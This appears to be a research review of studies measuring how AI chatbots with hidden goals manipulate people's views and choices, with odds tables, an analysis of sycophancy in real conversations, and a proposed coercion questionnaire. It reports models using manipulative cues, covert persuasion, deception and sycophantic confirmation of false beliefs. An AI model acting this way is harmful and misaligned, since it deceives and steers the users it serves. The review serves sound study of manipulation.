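Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured both propensity and efficacy, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants. It reports nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). In the policy experiments, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works within twenty minutes but often leaves people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

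Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side, while the others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In both chat conditions, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. It also had instructions not to invent facts or deceive in the "non-explicit steering" condition, and to use manipulative cues in the "explicit steering" condition.

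Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. They could also give up part of a real bonus to support a campaign, invest in their chosen strategy or try the supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements didn't exist, but participants learned this only at the end.

The researchers counted a view as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the model's side moved at least halfway from their starting point to the model's end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint.

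They reported the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome after a chat by the odds after the cards. In finance, 327 people flipped under explicit steering and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. After the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the chat did no better than the cards. The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts, with the odds ratios in brackets.

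| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Significant difference between the chats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) | No |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) | No |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) | Yes |
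| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) | No |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) | No |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) | No |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) | Yes |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) | Yes |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) | No |

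Both chats did significantly better than the cards on three of the four outcomes in policy and three in finance. The finance results look the most alarming partly because the finance cards were weak. They strengthened the views of only 17 percent of readers, compared with 58 percent in health, where the cards quoted invented reviews by other users. Explicit steering strengthened more people's views in health than in finance.

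On health topics, the non-explicit chat strengthened views significantly less than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on medical topics may have kept it close to its instructions, making the conversation dull.

People's actions generally changed less than their views. The clearest effect was on investing the bonus, which meant risking real money. Asking for an adviser is an odd measure of harm, since a professional might talk someone out of a bad investment.

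### Did the manipulative cues make the difference?

A chat differs from a set of cards in many ways besides manipulation, such as lasting longer and answering the person's own questions. A larger effect from a chat than from the cards may therefore show only that conversation persuades people. Comparing the two chats comes closest to isolating the effect of the manipulative cues, and the difference between them was significant for only three of the twelve outcomes.

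The researchers counted cues only in public policy, so the comparison is most informative there. A model judge looked for eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, and blaming or disparaging another group. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Despite this gap, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions.

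This doesn't prove that the cues had no effect. The counts for flipped views are compatible with explicit steering being anywhere from a few points less effective to about ten points more effective. Many people in the non-explicit group also saw a cue. If cues occurred independently, 37 percent of that group and 84 percent of the explicit group would see at least one cue over five replies. Only the non-explicit chat included the instruction not to deceive, so invented facts could explain the differences that did appear between the two chats. In health, participants also rated the explicitly steered chatbot as more knowledgeable, so it may just have held their interest better.

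The cue rates are uncertain. The researchers tested the judge using 499 replies from 271 conversations and 5,401 human labels. Its accuracy was 94.8 percent on clear examples but 57.3 percent on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a few of these harder cases, experts agreed more with the judge than with lay raters, but their agreement with the judge was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15).

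A separate test suggests that giving the model a hidden goal does produce cues. In conversations with simulated users, the judge found cues in 1.9 percent of replies when the model was only helping the user decide, 22.3 percent when it had a hidden goal and 64.5 percent when it also had instructions to manipulate. The last two rates are more than twice the rates with real people, so tests with simulated users may overstate how often a model manipulates.

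People were less likely to move towards a chatbot's view if it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so if it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they calculated. A model, like some carers, may also appeal to guilt because the person is resisting. The resistance would then explain both the appeal to guilt and the failure to persuade.

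The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in five of twelve. In policy and health, Indians were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to sign, donate or pay. These comparisons can't show whether Indians were more or less susceptible to AI, because they combined results from the chats and the cards, and because the policies and funds varied by country. They do show that people in India responded differently to the experiment as a whole, which is a good reason to test there.

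### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a chatbot with no hidden goal as its control, which is a better control than cards. Each of the 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each purchase or problem had four options, one good and three harmful. A harmful purchase might have a low price but a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants rated the options, talked with an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

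One agent was neutral. A second had a hidden goal to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows the share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

| Agent | Purchases: to harmful | Purchases: to good | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
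| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives 35.8 percent instead of 28.3 for the neutral agent, but the gap is large either way. Every participant talked with an agent, so conversation alone can't explain the gap. The list of tactics added almost nothing, which fits the null results in the policy experiments. A company that removed every named tactic from its assistant's instructions but left the sales target might therefore change very little.

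Even the agent without the list had information about each person's personality, instructions to consider the person's vulnerabilities, and a scoring system that rewarded it for harmful choices, so the experiment can't show what an agent given only a sales target would do. The decisions were also imaginary, with participants considering what they should do about problems the researchers had written for them. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to sway.

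### Predicting who will change their mind

Shen and colleagues found that labels for manipulation hardly track changes in belief across 1,035 conversations. They used the same conversations to test whether language models could predict people's reactions directly. They gave four models a transcript, a statement such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes" and the person's initial rating of it from 0 to 100, and had them predict the final rating.

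Their predictions of the change had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual change, far stronger than the manipulation labels had but too weak for judging a single conversation. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error of 20 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Information about people's personality and background made little consistent difference.

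Such a predictor may be more useful for estimating the average change across a group. GPT-4o underestimated this average by only about one point, but Llama 3.1 overestimated it by almost three. Llama's errors were also larger when the chatbot had a harmful aim, so relying on it could distort the most important comparison, between chatbots with and without such an aim. A hidden harmful aim doubled people's odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Researchers still need human participants to establish such effects, because even the best model mostly failed to predict which individuals would move.

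### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most experiments pay people to discuss a chosen subject for a few minutes, but in ordinary use that subject may never come up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the treatment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

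Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was barely statistically significant.

One reason was that the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 percent of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But this explains only part of the difference. The estimated effect on people who received the message was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below that of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but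 they were no more persuaded. The messages were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

These results are reassuring about covert political campaigns but less so about soft coercion by commercial agents. A customer who wants to cancel a subscription brings up the subject, so the agent doesn't need to wait for an opening. The agent can also argue at length, as the models did in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, where most people ended up with a sponsored book.

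Some effects last for weeks. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or was balanced. The favourable version moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found effects on moral judgements after about two weeks, although only 47 people completed the follow-up. Controlled trials of chatbots typically last only weeks, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a companion that someone has used for years.

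### Signs of harm in real conversations

Analysing existing conversations avoids the artificial setting of an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

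A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort a person's view of reality if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. This was the most common severe form, found in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

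The researchers also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as someone acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. One person said of such a message that "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not return to say so, and others never discover that the advice was wrong.

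Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the labels, and over 95 percent of them were within one level of a human rating. The scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Most of this was not soft coercion. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic agreement, which people often asked for and seem to have liked. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on such ratings could mistake these conversations for some of its best.

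### Whether people feel coerced

Psychiatric researchers also ask patients how coerced they feel, and measure this "perceived coercion" separately from what staff did. *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* (Lessard-Deschênes, Pariseau-Legault and colleagues, 2025) reviews 143 publications on the subject. It cites studies in which 74 to 80 percent of involuntary patients reported feeling coerced, but so did 22 to 25 percent of voluntary patients.

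In *Pathways to experienced coercion during psychiatric admission*, Silva, Morandi and colleagues (2024) examined what else is related to perceived coercion, using data from 225 patients in six Swiss hospitals. Their network analysis estimated how strongly each pair of measurements was related when all the others were held constant. Perceived coercion at admission had only a weak link with the number of formal measures such as seclusion or forced medication (0.09), and no link with severe informal pressure over money, housing, criminal justice or child custody. Patients who felt more involved in the decision to admit them felt less coerced, and this was the strongest link (−0.39).

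Staff behaviour may still matter more than these results suggest. Forcing someone into hospital may make them feel coerced because it excludes them from the decision, and an analysis that holds involvement constant leaves out that part of the effect. The four questions about informal pressure also omitted its milder forms. The study does suggest that counting coercive acts can't replace asking patients how coerced they felt.

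A newer questionnaire, the P-PSY35, covers everyday pressure more fully. Golay, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of perceived pressures in psychiatry*, developed it with a peer specialist who had experience of mental illness, and tested it on 274 patients. Patients rate 35 statements about the past three months from 0 to 4, including statements about relatives begging them to accept treatment and professionals ignoring their choices. Total scores had a correlation of 0.49 with a simple ten-point rating of how coerced patients felt, so some people evidently experience a lot of pressure without feeling very coerced, or the reverse.

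### A questionnaire for AI users

Researchers could adapt many of these statements for a questionnaire for AI users. The table gives a proposed statement for each kind of steering. Researchers would have to test the wording with users.

| Kind of steering | Nearest subject in the P-PSY35 | Possible statement for AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | – | "When I said no, it changed the subject." |
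| Deceit | Professionals hid information that didn't fit their plans | "I found out later that it had misled me." |
| Persistent persuasion | Relatives begged the patient to accept treatment | "It kept arguing after I had decided." |
| Emotional pressure | Professionals said a refusal would make them sad or angry | "It made me feel bad about refusing." |
| Offer | Privileges depended on cooperation | "It offered me something on condition that I agreed." |
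| Threat | Someone threatened to withdraw financial aid | "It said I would lose something if I refused." |
| Obstacles | – | "Saying no took much more effort than saying yes." |
| Disregard | Professionals ignored the patient's choices | "It ignored what I had decided." |

The P-PSY35 does not cover distraction or the arrangement of surroundings. Given the Swiss results, the questionnaire should also cover whether people felt they had enough say in what happened. It could be short, since in simulations of a version of the P-PSY35 that chooses each question based on earlier answers, half of the patients needed ten questions or fewer.

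Only people who discovered the deceit can agree with the statement about it, and this is the main weakness of any such questionnaire. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 87 percent of people who discussed purchases with the agent that had only a hidden goal called it helpful, and only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The agent with the list of tactics aroused suspicion in 29 percent, although it was no more effective. The researchers had not asked directly about motives, so more people may have had doubts than mentioned them. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, participants rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, even though one used manipulative cues over three times as often as the other.

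Low scores can therefore mean that an assistant doesn't steer people or that it steers them without their noticing. Suppose one assistant openly pressures 20 percent of its users, and four fifths of those users notice. Another deceives 60 percent, and a tenth of them notice. On the questionnaire, 16 percent of the first assistant's users would report steering and only 6 percent of the second's, so the second would look better. A company could lower its score by hiding its methods.

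Comparing large groups helps a little. In Velez and colleagues' study, voters who used the covert chatbot suspected it of trying to persuade them slightly more than the control group did, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to keep using it. A difference that small would not show in any one person's answers, and the researchers could detect it only because they had randomly assigned people to the two chatbots.

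Researchers can also tell people what happened and then ask again. Shen and colleagues revealed the chatbot's hidden aim at the end and asked whether it was morally wrong. A company could tell customers that a deadline was false and ask whether they would have kept the subscription anyway. Some would say yes to avoid feeling foolish, and others might say no because they were angry about the lie. A randomized comparison with customers who never saw the deadline would show how many decisions it changed, but not which customers would have decided differently.
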